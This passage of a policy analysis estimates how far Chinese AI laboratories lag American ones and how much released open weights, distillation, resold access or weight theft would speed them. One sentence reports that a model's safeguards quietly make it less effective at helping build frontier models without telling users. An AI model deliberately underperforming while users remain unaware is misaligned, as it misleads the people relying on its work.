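Luck affects which model passes a threshold first. Suppose an evaluator tests ten closed models and three open ones, all equally able. The highest score will probably belong to a closed model, because the closed group had more chances of a lucky result. Evaluators often test more closed models than open ones, so methods that record only the first model past each threshold tend to exaggerate the lag. These methods exaggerate it further if evaluators never test the first open model that would have passed. Combining many tests reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct for untested models.

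Test conditions can shift a result by more than the lag. In the Lyptus study that The Decoder describes, GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours when it could process two million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months, that difference equals ten months of progress. A comparison is fair only if both models have the same token limit, and even then the lag may differ at another limit. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best out of open models and so probably underestimated them slightly.

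Public benchmarks have the opposite bias. Developers can practise on published tests, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI writes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro fits this pattern. The choice of tests can also bias results. Moonshot published 35 benchmarks with Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but scaling01 counts 24 tests of vision or agent tasks in the set and none of cyber or serious mathematics. Moonshot may simply have chosen tests that suit its customers, but results on this selection can't show that the two models are equal overall.

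Public comparisons make the follower look closer than it is because they leave out models the leader has not released. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation of its index. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. In July, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 and were holding them back. Both were public by late October, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166, six points above the July record. If scaling01 was right about the timing, the July comparisons missed a substantial part of the American lead.

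Because the best open models are Chinese, their lag behind the public frontier is an upper limit on China's. In the spring of 2026, China's actual lag in publicly available models was probably close to that limit. In Epoch AI's data, Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Alibaba offered only as a service, scored 149.1 points, while the open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. If a Chinese company had a stronger model internally, China's true lag would be shorter. The limit does not cover China's lag behind American models that are unavailable outside the companies that made them, and it is only as reliable as the tests used to measure it.

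### A range for December 2026

A reasonable backward-looking estimate for December 2026 puts China three to eight months behind the best public American models. The low end is Raschka's estimate from Artificial Analysis scores, and the high end is CAISI's. CAISI's figure dates from the spring, but it draws on private tests, and the autumn estimates of the lag in cyber and vision are nearly as high.

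For a model at today's public frontier, L probably lies between three and twelve months. The right value depends on the use:

| Use | Backward-looking lag | Reasonable L |
|---|---|---|
| Routine coding and office work | 3–4 months | 3–5 months |
| General reasoning and research | 4–8 months | 6–12 months |
| Building exploits and attacking networks | 6–7 months | 5–9 months |

The values of L are judgements. For routine work, there is little evidence that China will need much longer than it has in the past. For general reasoning, the low end is Epoch AI's stricter estimate, and the high end allows for the recent jump in American scores. For exploits, GLM-5.3 supports the low end, and scaling01's forecasts for matching Mythos Preview overall support the high end. An analyst who needs a single value for an unspecified use could choose seven months.

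Most releases are not at the frontier, and an older or weaker model has a shorter L. If a company publishes a model that only matches the closed frontier of four months ago, and China would need seven months to reach today's frontier, about three months remain. For a model that its developer has not yet released in any form, the analyst should add its lead over the public frontier. That lead was at least six weeks for Mythos Preview, if the version Anthropic's staff had in February was as good as the one the company announced.

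All these figures measure China's lag with its present chips and access to American services. They reflect whatever Chinese laboratories gain from distillation, so the lag would grow if that access ended.

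## Counting the rival's other routes to the capability

A rival that cannot download a model can train its own, distil a closed one, buy access through resellers, steal the weights, or wait for another country to release a model as good. To judge what a release adds, an analyst needs to know how fast each route works and whether it delivers the same thing as a download.

Some of these routes overlap, so an analyst cannot simply add their rates. Distillation, for instance, produces training data that a laboratory then uses in its own training run, so the measured lags already include its effect. Theft and foreign releases are closer to independent, so each can have its own rate.

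### Training its own model

In its technical paper for V4, DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best models, as Chris McGuire notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). McGuire puts the American lead at about seven months. Both estimates fall within the previous section's range of three to twelve months.

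Computing power is China's main constraint. In *Moonshot, Revisited*, Colville describes meeting three Moonshot researchers in Beijing in April 2026. One thought the company was unlikely to catch up with American laboratories because it had too few chips. American officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, and they have accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted chips abroad. If they are right, stricter enforcement of export controls would lengthen the time China needs to reach the capability without the released model.

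### Distillation: the accusations and the replies

The most detailed public record of distillation is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026). The company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives the token volumes in the last column.

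| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | 130–325 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, computer use, vision | 34–85 billion |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions | 1.5–4 billion |

Michael Horowitz, also writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes all the accounts and exchanges to DeepSeek, but by Anthropic's count DeepSeek was responsible for less than 1% of the exchanges. OpenAI separately accused DeepSeek the same month, telling a congressional committee that it had seen signs of continuing attempts to distil its models, according to Defense One (2026).

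Anthropic says it identified the laboratories with high confidence, in some cases tracing accounts to particular researchers. It did not publish the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused. None of the three companies seems to have replied publicly at the time.

In a White House memorandum on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation (Associated Press, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, 2026). He named no company. He promised to share information with American developers and look for ways to hold the culprits accountable, but he accepted that legitimate distillation is an essential part of the industry.

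In Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), Chinese academics replied that Washington was applying a double standard. They pointed out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley had built the early chat models Alpaca and Vicuna with data from OpenAI's GPT models.

The July accusation was more specific. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later, Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot "distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying* (2026). He presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into the model, Chow (2026) noted in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Greg Brockman of OpenAI thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's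 models, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, answered US claims of IP theft by remarking sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). China's commerce ministry made the same point about timing in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It added that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, though it named none.

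The timing rules out Fable as the source of most of K3's ability, since nobody trains a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights) from scratch in two weeks. Fable could still have contributed to the last stages of training. Moonshot may also have had more than 15 days, because Willison (2026) was already quoting Anthropic's description of Fable 5's safeguards on 10 June. The best technical evidence comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who, Colville reports, tested K3 and concluded that it had learned from an older Claude model's data but not from Fable's. That fits Anthropic's accusation in February better than Kratsios's in July. Moonshot probably trained on Claude's outputs, but nobody has shown publicly that Fable's were among them.

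### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Anthropic says that the rapid advances of these laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. McGuire thinks that distillation saves DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but gives no calculation. In July, American officials called distillation theft, and one called it a "heist". Kratsios made a more modest claim in his April memorandum. He wrote that distilled copies do not match the full performance of the original but can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost (quoted in Lebovic, 2026, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*).

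Lambert accepts that data on the scale of Anthropic's total could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, the later stages that turn a predictor of text into a useful assistant. The total is roughly 8 to 20 times the amount used for one stage of fine-tuning Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, which took about 20 billion tokens. He expects that DeepSeek's small share had a negligible effect.

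Even so, he does not consider distillation a crucial factor. Outputs from a stronger model sometimes make the weaker one worse, so a laboratory needs research skill to use them. The best models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The model has to learn from its own attempts, not another model's answers, and producing those attempts takes most of the computing power at this stage.

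Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, also argues that stopping the extraction of answers from American models would slow Chinese progress without stopping it, though he favours sanctions on laboratories that commit large-scale fraud. He traces DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and regards Moonshot's method of running many AI agents together as the company's own invention. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* names two architectural designs, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, as the basis of K3, and a laboratory cannot copy an architecture by collecting a model's answers.

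A small test by Lebovic also suggests that copying isn't the whole explanation. It used ten security flaws that his team had found but not made public, so no developer could have trained a model on them. The Chinese model GLM 5.1 found and exploited more of them than Claude Opus 4.6, which GLM's makers had allegedly distilled. If they did distil it, something else must account for the difference. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM 5.1.

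Lambert and Fedasiuk have the stronger argument, but even if they are right, distillation could save China several months. Nobody has published an estimate of the time saved, and Lambert doubts that anyone could easily measure it. An analyst can account for this uncertainty by trying several values. For example, if China needs seven months with distillation and would need nine without it, a release is worth two more months once American companies have blocked distillation.

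The more Chinese laboratories learn by distilling a closed model, the sooner they will match it, and the less time they would save if its developer published the weights. Officials who think distillation explains most of China's progress should therefore expect releases to matter less while it continues than they would if the government ended it.

Distillation works only on a model that the laboratory doing it can query. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It could not have done this with a model that Anthropic kept for its own staff.

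### Buying access through intermediaries

A rival that needs only a model's answers can often get them within days. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but resellers do, and Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. One of the researchers Colville met said he wrote his code with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and no longer even read the result. So bought access can speed up a laboratory's work without any distillation.

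Access through a provider is a weaker substitute for anything secret or essential, because the provider can monitor use and withdraw access. As the February accusation showed, the provider can sometimes work out who is behind a false account. The answers may also be unreliable on some subjects. In the passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic explains that Fable 5's safeguards make it less effective at helping to build frontier models, and that users are not told. A Chinese laboratory therefore cannot be sure it is getting Fable's best work on the subject that matters most to it.

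For routine programming, then, an American release adds little for a Chinese company that already buys access to an equally good model. But an intelligence service that will not send its questions to an American company gets the capability sooner, by as long as it would have waited for a Chinese equivalent.

### Stealing the weights

Theft is the closest substitute for a release, because the thief gets the same file. It can even be better for the rival, since a spy may steal a model the developer has never offered to anyone.

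Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, used the possibility of theft to defend open releases in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*. He argued that closing American models would not stop states able to steal them, and would mostly keep the models from people who do not steal, such as start-ups and universities. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, recommends the essay as one of the clearest explanations of why Meta publishes models.

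The possibility of theft greatly reduces the value of a release only if theft would be fast. Suppose China would take seven months on average to train an equivalent model and has a 20% chance of stealing the weights within a year. If both routes succeed at constant rates, the possibility of theft shortens the average wait only to 6.2 months. A 50% chance of theft within a year shortens it to 5.0 months, and a 90% chance to 3.0. Even in the 90% case, a release would give China the model three months sooner on average.

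Zuckerberg's argument is stronger for a state with good spies and weak laboratories. If such a state would need five years to train an equivalent model, a 20% chance each year of stealing one cuts its average wait from 60 months to 28. That is still a long wait, and another country would probably release an equivalent model sooner.

The public accusations of theft against Chinese laboratories concern model outputs and chips, not weights, so they give little support to the idea that stealing weights is easy. If MiniMax had held Claude's weights, it would probably not have needed 13 million exchanges with Claude through false accounts. This is only weak evidence that no weights have been stolen, because an intelligence service might have taken a model without being caught or telling a commercial laboratory.

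Stored at one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes and fits on a portable drive, but developers can also make theft harder by limiting who may copy the files and watching for large transfers out of their networks. Zuckerberg is right to warn that a closed model with poor security may reach a rival while remaining unavailable to everyone else. That risk supports better security at least as much as it supports publication, which removes any chance of keeping the model from the rival.

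A stolen model is also harder to use widely. A state that wants to hide the theft has to confine the model to a few trusted organisations, whereas any company, university or army unit can use a published one openly.

### Waiting for another country's release

If a foreign open release is as good as the withheld model, it gives the rival everything the withheld model would have. Lambert's timeline lists one such release in each month from June to August 2026, so a country content with the best open model available had to wait only about a month for a better one.

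China currently gains little from other countries' open models, because the best ones are its own. Its laboratories do learn from one another's models, and Moonshot built Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's published architecture. The United States gains more from foreign open models. In March 2026 the American company Cursor released Composer 2, a programming model, and then admitted building it on the open weights of Kimi K2.5. According to Fudan University, a Cursor employee said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing power.

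A state that relies on this route cannot control when the next release comes or how good it is. Companies may also stop publishing as their models become more dangerous. When Colville asked a Moonshot engineer whether he would publish a model that could hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos, the engineer answered "Yes, probably", then said he was not sure.

### What a download gives that these routes do not

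Published weights give the rival complete access to the model, including abilities that nobody thought to extract through a hosted service. That access is certain from the day of release, and the developer cannot monitor or end it.

A state that trains an equivalent model controls it as fully as one it could download, but gets it later and has to use scarce chips. Stealing a model gives the state nearly everything that downloading one would, but the theft may fail. Distillation reproduces only part of what the original can do. Anyone who buys access has to trust a foreign company to keep their questions private and to keep providing the service. These shortcomings matter most to armed forces and intelligence services, and least to a business that wants help with ordinary code.

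The rival may still prefer another route if the published model is weak. A Chinese software company would probably rather pay for access to the best closed model than download a free one that is six months behind. The download is worth most when the developer has never offered the model as a service, because the rival could not otherwise query it or buy access to it. Its only alternatives would be to steal the weights or wait for a laboratory somewhere to build an equivalent.

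## Estimating what the rival's laboratories gain from the weights

A rival's laboratories can use a released model as a starting point for training their own. This gain is separate from the gain from using the model itself, and it can last longer. Its size depends on which method the laboratory uses and how much work remains afterwards.

### Training the released model further

Fine-tuning is quick because a finished model already has most of the abilities the laboratory wants. When the American company Thinking Machines released its open model Inkling in July 2026, it had Inkling write and run a job to fine-tune itself to avoid the letter e. The job took about 27 minutes. *UnifiedCrawl* (2024) took on a harder task, adapting a multilingual model of 4.5 billion parameters to Amharic. Training much smaller models from scratch with the same computing power gave substantially worse results.

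Continued pretraining resumes a model's original training, in which it learns to predict the next token in large amounts of text, but with text the new laboratory has chosen. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) compares two small models with the same architecture. One started from TinyLlama, an existing model trained mainly on English, and scored 27.1 on a Portuguese benchmark. The other, trained from scratch, scored 11.7 after 120 billion tokens of Portuguese. According to the paper, starting from an existing model is better even if the model trained from scratch is trained on twice as much Portuguese.

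Those builders had little data and few chips. A better guide to what a strong laboratory gains is Composer 2, the programming model that Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages, continued pretraining on a mixture dominated by code and then reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. It gives these scores:

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
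|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (the base) | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

CursorBench consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, and it probably overstates Composer 2's ability, because Cursor trained the model with the same tools on similar work. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software, Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 under its own test conditions, so Composer 2 shows almost no improvement over Kimi K2.5 there. Still, Cursor had never pretrained a frontier model, and it came close to the best closed models in one field.

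Kimi K2.5 accounted for about a quarter of the total computing power behind Composer 2, so Cursor would have needed about a third more than it used to train the whole model itself. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total for Composer 2.5, which came out two months later on the same base, so the base saved only about 15%. These shares leave out the experiments and data work that Moonshot did before its final training run, so the true saving was larger. But the base matters less as a laboratory does more of its own training.

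### Learning from the model's probabilities

Before a model writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Hosted services do not reveal enough of these probabilities for distillation in the original, technical sense. Interconnects points out that a laboratory that buys access can therefore only imitate the model's answers. Anyone with the weights can read all the probabilities. If a sentence in the training text continues with "dog", ordinary training treats every other word as wrong, while the released model's probabilities also show that "puppy" would have been nearly as good and "carburettor" would not.

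The student model learns by reducing a combined error:

error = (1 − α) × error on the actual next token + α × distance from the teacher's probabilities

The number α (alpha) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how closely the student follows the teacher instead of the text.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a student of 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers and six values of α. The best results roughly matched what an ordinary model of the same size would achieve with 70 to 90 billion tokens, so the student needed about 30% to 40% less data. These results are close to the most a laboratory could expect from this method, because they use the best teacher and the best α for each measure.

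Running the teacher also takes computing power. In *Knowledge Distillation vs. Pretraining from Scratch under a Fixed (Computation) Budget* (2024), small models processed tokens about 1.8 times as fast when trained without a teacher, enough to cancel a 40% saving in data. More elaborate forms of distillation still outperformed training from scratch on the same computing budget. A laboratory can also store the teacher's probabilities and reuse them for several students, an option that *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) includes in its compute calculations. Those calculations depend heavily on whether the laboratory has to train the teacher itself, which it doesn't if it downloads one.

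A teacher can improve a student that is stronger than it is. In Lu and Liu's experiments, a teacher with less than half the student's parameters and less training data improved the student's accuracy by 1.3%. Among the teachers trained on the most data, the largest improved accuracy less than two smaller ones did. A released model could therefore help even a laboratory that has already overtaken it somewhat. But a teacher that differed from the student only in its random starting point improved accuracy by 1.5%, so a laboratory could get much the same benefit from a model it already has.

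The largest measured saving comes later in training. Reinforcement learning often gives a model a single grade for a whole answer. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token, so the student gets feedback throughout. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a grade conveys a fixed amount of information per answer, while the information in the teacher's feedback grows with the answer's length. Alibaba tried both methods from the same starting point on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and brought the model to 67.6% on a mathematics competition. Distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and brought it to 74.4%.

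This tenfold saving applies to one stage of training a small model. A leading laboratory's own model might be as good as any teacher it could download. For that case, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proposes a method in which a strong student learns from how a weaker teacher changed during reinforcement learning. The laboratory needs the teacher's weights from before and after that stage, so it cannot use the method if the developer publishes only the finished model.

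### Using the model to write training data

A laboratory can also have the model write examples, then train its own model on them. DeepSeek passed much of R1's reasoning ability to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models by training them on 800,000 examples, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts at about 4 billion tokens. The trained model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on the same test but only 33.8% on a test of graduate-level science, less than half of R1's score.

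Epoch AI calculates that these students needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models to reach their science scores, and at least hundreds of times less for mathematics. Because the two figures differ so much, it distrusts savings measured on single tests. It infers a several-fold saving for broad ability, but calls the evidence patchy. One of its examples is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. Distillation was only part of Olmo 3's training, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation.

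Hosted services can also supply training data, but they usually hide the model's reasoning, which a laboratory with open weights can see in full. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, says that data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. Lambert also suggests that open models may be easier to distil from because a laboratory can modify them. The strongest model is often not the best teacher, and builders of fully open models have had trouble switching to stronger teachers.

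Beren Millidge (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, thinks people overrate borrowed data. It mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning by teaching it to solve some tasks, so that training has successes to strengthen. The larger gains come afterwards, from the model's own attempts. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without borrowed reasoning, though less efficiently. In Millidge's experience, the usual problems are a lack of varied practice tasks and errors in automatic grading, which a laboratory has to solve itself.

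Zyphra also trains on other companies' outputs, so Millidge has some interest in defending the practice, but Lambert describes the stages of training in much the same way. The argument applies more to training on a model's outputs than to starting from its weights, because a laboratory that continues training the released model keeps whatever the developer's reinforcement learning achieved.

### Copying the design, and the dispute over Yi

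A released model's files reveal its architecture, meaning how its layers work and connect. A laboratory that copies a proven architecture can skip some experiments and use software already written for it. The best-known dispute over such copying concerns Yi-34B, which the Chinese start-up 01.AI published in November 2023.

On the hosting site Hugging Face, the developer ehartford pointed out that Yi had exactly Llama's architecture, apart from new names for two components, and asked 01.AI to restore the usual names so that existing tools would work. 01.AI agreed and apologised. It said it had changed the names during experiments and forgotten to change them back. It also told Chinese outlets that the design followed GPT's proven structure, according to TechNode (2023).

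Newspapers treated 01.AI's Yi model as evidence of dependence on Meta's technology. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits ‘oversight’ in changing name of AI model* described Yi as built on Llama, but also quoted 01.AI as saying that models with the same architecture can have completely different training data. In February 2024, the New York Times wrote that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology and trained its system with new data.

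EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, replied that the newspaper had misread the Hugging Face discussion. A model can share another's architecture without using its weights, and nearly all large language models have very similar architectures. Meta had not invented the distinctive parts of Llama 2's design. Google researchers had published two of them, the SwiGLU activation function and grouped-query attention, and a Chinese company, Zhuiyi Technology, had introduced the method Llama 2 uses to track word positions. 01.AI had assembled its own English and Chinese dataset and built its own training infrastructure. EleutherAI notes that 01.AI's technical report, *Yi* (2024), calls a standard architecture sufficient and says that preparing the data takes far more effort.

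EleutherAI is right that Yi is not evidence that a Chinese company needed Llama's weights. Sharing Llama's design still had some value, because so much software was built for its architecture and naming that, as EleutherAI observes, a developer who departed from them was at a disadvantage. But 01.AI could have copied the design from a published description, so this value did not depend on Meta releasing the weights.

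### What the weights leave out

Meta said almost nothing about the contents of Llama 2's training data and did not release the training code or infrastructure. A laboratory with the weights also cannot see the order of training or the failed experiments behind the model.

Composer 2 shows how much a laboratory has to add to the released weights. Cursor supplied a large dataset of code and wrote its own low-level software for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The main training job ran on chips in three regions. For reinforcement learning, Cursor also needed a system that could run hundreds of thousands of simulated computers at once so the model could practise on realistic programming tasks.

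How much a laboratory gains from the same weights depends partly on its skill. In *Reuse, Don't Retrain*, Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues (2024) continued training a model of 15 billion parameters at Nvidia. Their careful choice of new data and learning rate (how strongly each training step changes the weights) raised the model's average accuracy by 9% compared with continuing on the original data. A skilled laboratory may therefore get more from a download than a less skilled one, even though the less skilled one has more to gain.

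A laboratory that only adapts other people's models does not learn to pretrain its own. When the base model becomes obsolete, the laboratory has to wait for another release. This is a serious limit for a state with weak laboratories, but a less serious one for China, whose leading companies already have their own data, methods and infrastructure.

### Catching up and overtaking

Epoch AI asks in *Keeping up with the GPTs* whether laboratories with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete with them. Many Chinese companies are in that position. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI considers three ways to make up the difference: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods can take a follower past the leader, while the other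 two mainly help it catch up, which puts it in a better position to overtake later.

Epoch AI argues that any of these matters to the competition only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a new method halves the computing power that both sides need, a leader's tenfold advantage stays tenfold. If borrowing lets only the follower do the same work with a third of the computing power, the advantage shrinks to a little over threefold.

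By this test, Epoch AI doubts that copying a leader's methods changes much. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, but leaders read followers' research too. Even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release might need three months to train its own, while the leader kept advancing. Training on a leader's outputs passes the test better, because the leader has little to learn from its own older model. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that this shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several without closing it.

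Released weights also help the two sides unequally. If an American company publishes a model slightly behind the frontier, the leading American laboratories gain little from it as a starting point for further training, while a Chinese laboratory may gain a good deal. If the release also reveals a new design, both sides can use the design.

Epoch AI's condition concerns the size of the leader's advantage, which is only part of what a release is worth. A Chinese laboratory that builds a better model two months sooner benefits even if an American laboratory also gains two months. For uses that require a certain level of ability, such as finding a particular kind of software flaw, this absolute gain may matter more than the size of the lead.

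### Chinese laboratories and Llama

Llama's history in China offers a test of these arguments. Meta released the first Llama in February 2023, and by April researchers had adapted it to Chinese. *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca* (2023) reports that Llama's vocabulary covered fewer than a thousand Chinese characters and split each of the others into three or four tokens, which made Chinese text slow to process. The researchers enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 49,953 tokens and trained the model further. Adapting the model took much less work than building one, but the English-centred release was not ready for Chinese use without it.

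Many companies followed the same route. In March 2024, the South China Morning Post reported that Premier Li Qiang had been shown slides at a Beijing research institute warning that most Chinese models were built on Llama and that the country had "a serious lack of self-sufficiency". The slides carried the logo of Zhipu, which said it had built its own 100-billion-parameter model and so had a reason to stress its competitors' dependence. Some of the models described as built on Llama may, like Yi, have shared only its architecture. But NBR's *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* also found some of China's most dynamic AI companies using Llama 2 and then Llama 3.

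The best Chinese laboratories no longer needed Llama by January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Borrowing then reversed, with developers elsewhere building on Chinese models. According to Stanford HAI, 63% of the new fine-tuned and derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese ones.

Yi helps show how much time Llama 2 could have saved Chinese laboratories. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. The Decoder reported that 01.AI's benchmark results, published that November, put Yi-34B level with or ahead of the largest Llama 2 model, which had more than twice as many parameters. If those results are a fair guide, China had an equivalent of Llama 2 about four months after its release, without using its weights. 01.AI also published Yi, so other Chinese companies had a domestic alternative from then on. The slides in March 2024 therefore described what companies were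 using, which was not necessarily what they needed.

Four months is a better estimate of what Llama 2's weights were worth than the nearly two years that Chinese companies used Llama. Llama may have helped China more than this overall, since some engineers may have learned their trade on it.

### An American company with a Chinese teacher

A state with the world's leading laboratories can also gain from a rival's weaker model, as the training of Inkling shows. Thinking Machines pretrained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video, then fine-tuned it on data from open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, before starting reinforcement learning. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also reported the use of Kimi's data. Thinking Machines says this fine-tuning used only a small fraction of the computing power and that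 most went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Inkling's method of dividing work among specialised parts of its network largely follows that of another Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.

Thinking Machines reports that Inkling scores about the same as Kimi K2.5 on a broad exam of expert knowledge (29.7% against 29.4%) and higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line (63.8% against 51.3%). These results fit Millidge's account, in which borrowed data gets a model started and later training can take it past its teacher.

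American companies already had much better models than Kimi K2.5, but Thinking Machines could not freely learn from them. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that the terms of GPT and Claude prohibit using their outputs in this way, while Moonshot's open model could be used legally. Kimi K2.5 therefore helped a company that was behind its American rivals, but it did not advance the American frontier. Claude Fable 5 scored 53.3% on the same exam of expert knowledge.

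A smaller Chinese company already has a strong domestic model to use as a teacher, so an American release of similar quality would help it less than Kimi K2.5 helped Thinking Machines.

### From savings to months

An analyst can turn these savings into months in three steps. The first is to work out how much the release reduces the laboratory's total need for computing power. A saving at one stage affects only that stage:

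S = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here s is the saving at one stage, p is that stage's share of the laboratory's computing power, and S is the overall saving. If the tenfold saving in the Qwen3 experiment applied to a stage that takes a fifth of a laboratory's computing power, S would be only 1.22, because the other four-fifths of the work would need as much computing power as before. Epoch AI finds that laboratories spend most of their computing power on experiments, so even a fifth may be too high.

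The next step is to ask how long the laboratory would otherwise have waited for the same improvement. If its effective computing power, counting both more chips and better methods, grows by a factor of g each year, then:

months gained = 12 × ln(S) / ln(g)

The value of g for Chinese laboratories is uncertain, so the table uses two illustrative values.

| Case | Overall saving (S) | Months if g = 4 | Months if g = 10 |
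|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold saving on a fifth of the work | 1.22 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Base supplies a quarter of the total, as for Composer 2 | 1.33 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Threefold saving overall, one reading of Epoch AI's "several-fold" | 3 | 9.5 | 5.7 |

A laboratory whose computing power grows slowly gains more months from the same saving in computation. Export controls that slow a rival's growth in computing power therefore make each released model more valuable to it as a base for further training.

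Finally, the analyst excludes what the rival could have saved without the release. Suppose using Kimi K3.1 Pro as a base would save a Chinese laboratory 25% of its computing power, and using a new American model would save it 30%. The release then multiplies the laboratory's effective computing power by 0.75/0.70, or 1.07, which is worth about 11 to 18 days. The gain should also not exceed L, the time until the rival has an equally good base of its own. If L is seven months, the 9.5-month gain in the table falls to seven months.

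The weights of a model at today's closed American frontier would probably let a leading Chinese laboratory finish its next model one to three months sooner. The lower figures in the table support that range. The threefold case is probably too high, because Chinese laboratories already get part of that saving from hosted services and from one another. For a model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the gain is more likely to be days or a few weeks. A state whose laboratories could not pretrain a good model might save years, but only compared with building one alone, since it could use a Chinese release instead.

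These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Most of the measured savings come from small models, and the conversion assumes that the laboratory's main constraint is computing power. If it is short of good data or practice tasks, as Millidge's account suggests it may be, the same saving gains it less time. The estimates could also be too low, because the formula leaves out the experiments that a good design makes unnecessary and any research work that the released model does for the laboratory.

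The one to three months apply to the rival's next model, while L applies to the released model's abilities, so an analyst should not add them. If L is seven months, the rival gets the released model's abilities seven months early and its own next model one to three months early.

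## Checking whether the rival can run the model at scale

A state that downloads a model gains the model's abilities early only if it has the chips to run it. Running a trained model, called inference, takes more hardware as more people use the model at once. Kimi K3 is a useful example because it is one of the largest open models and several groups have published instructions for running it.

### From parameters to chips

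The space that a model's weights take up depends on the number of parameters and how many bits the file uses for each:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

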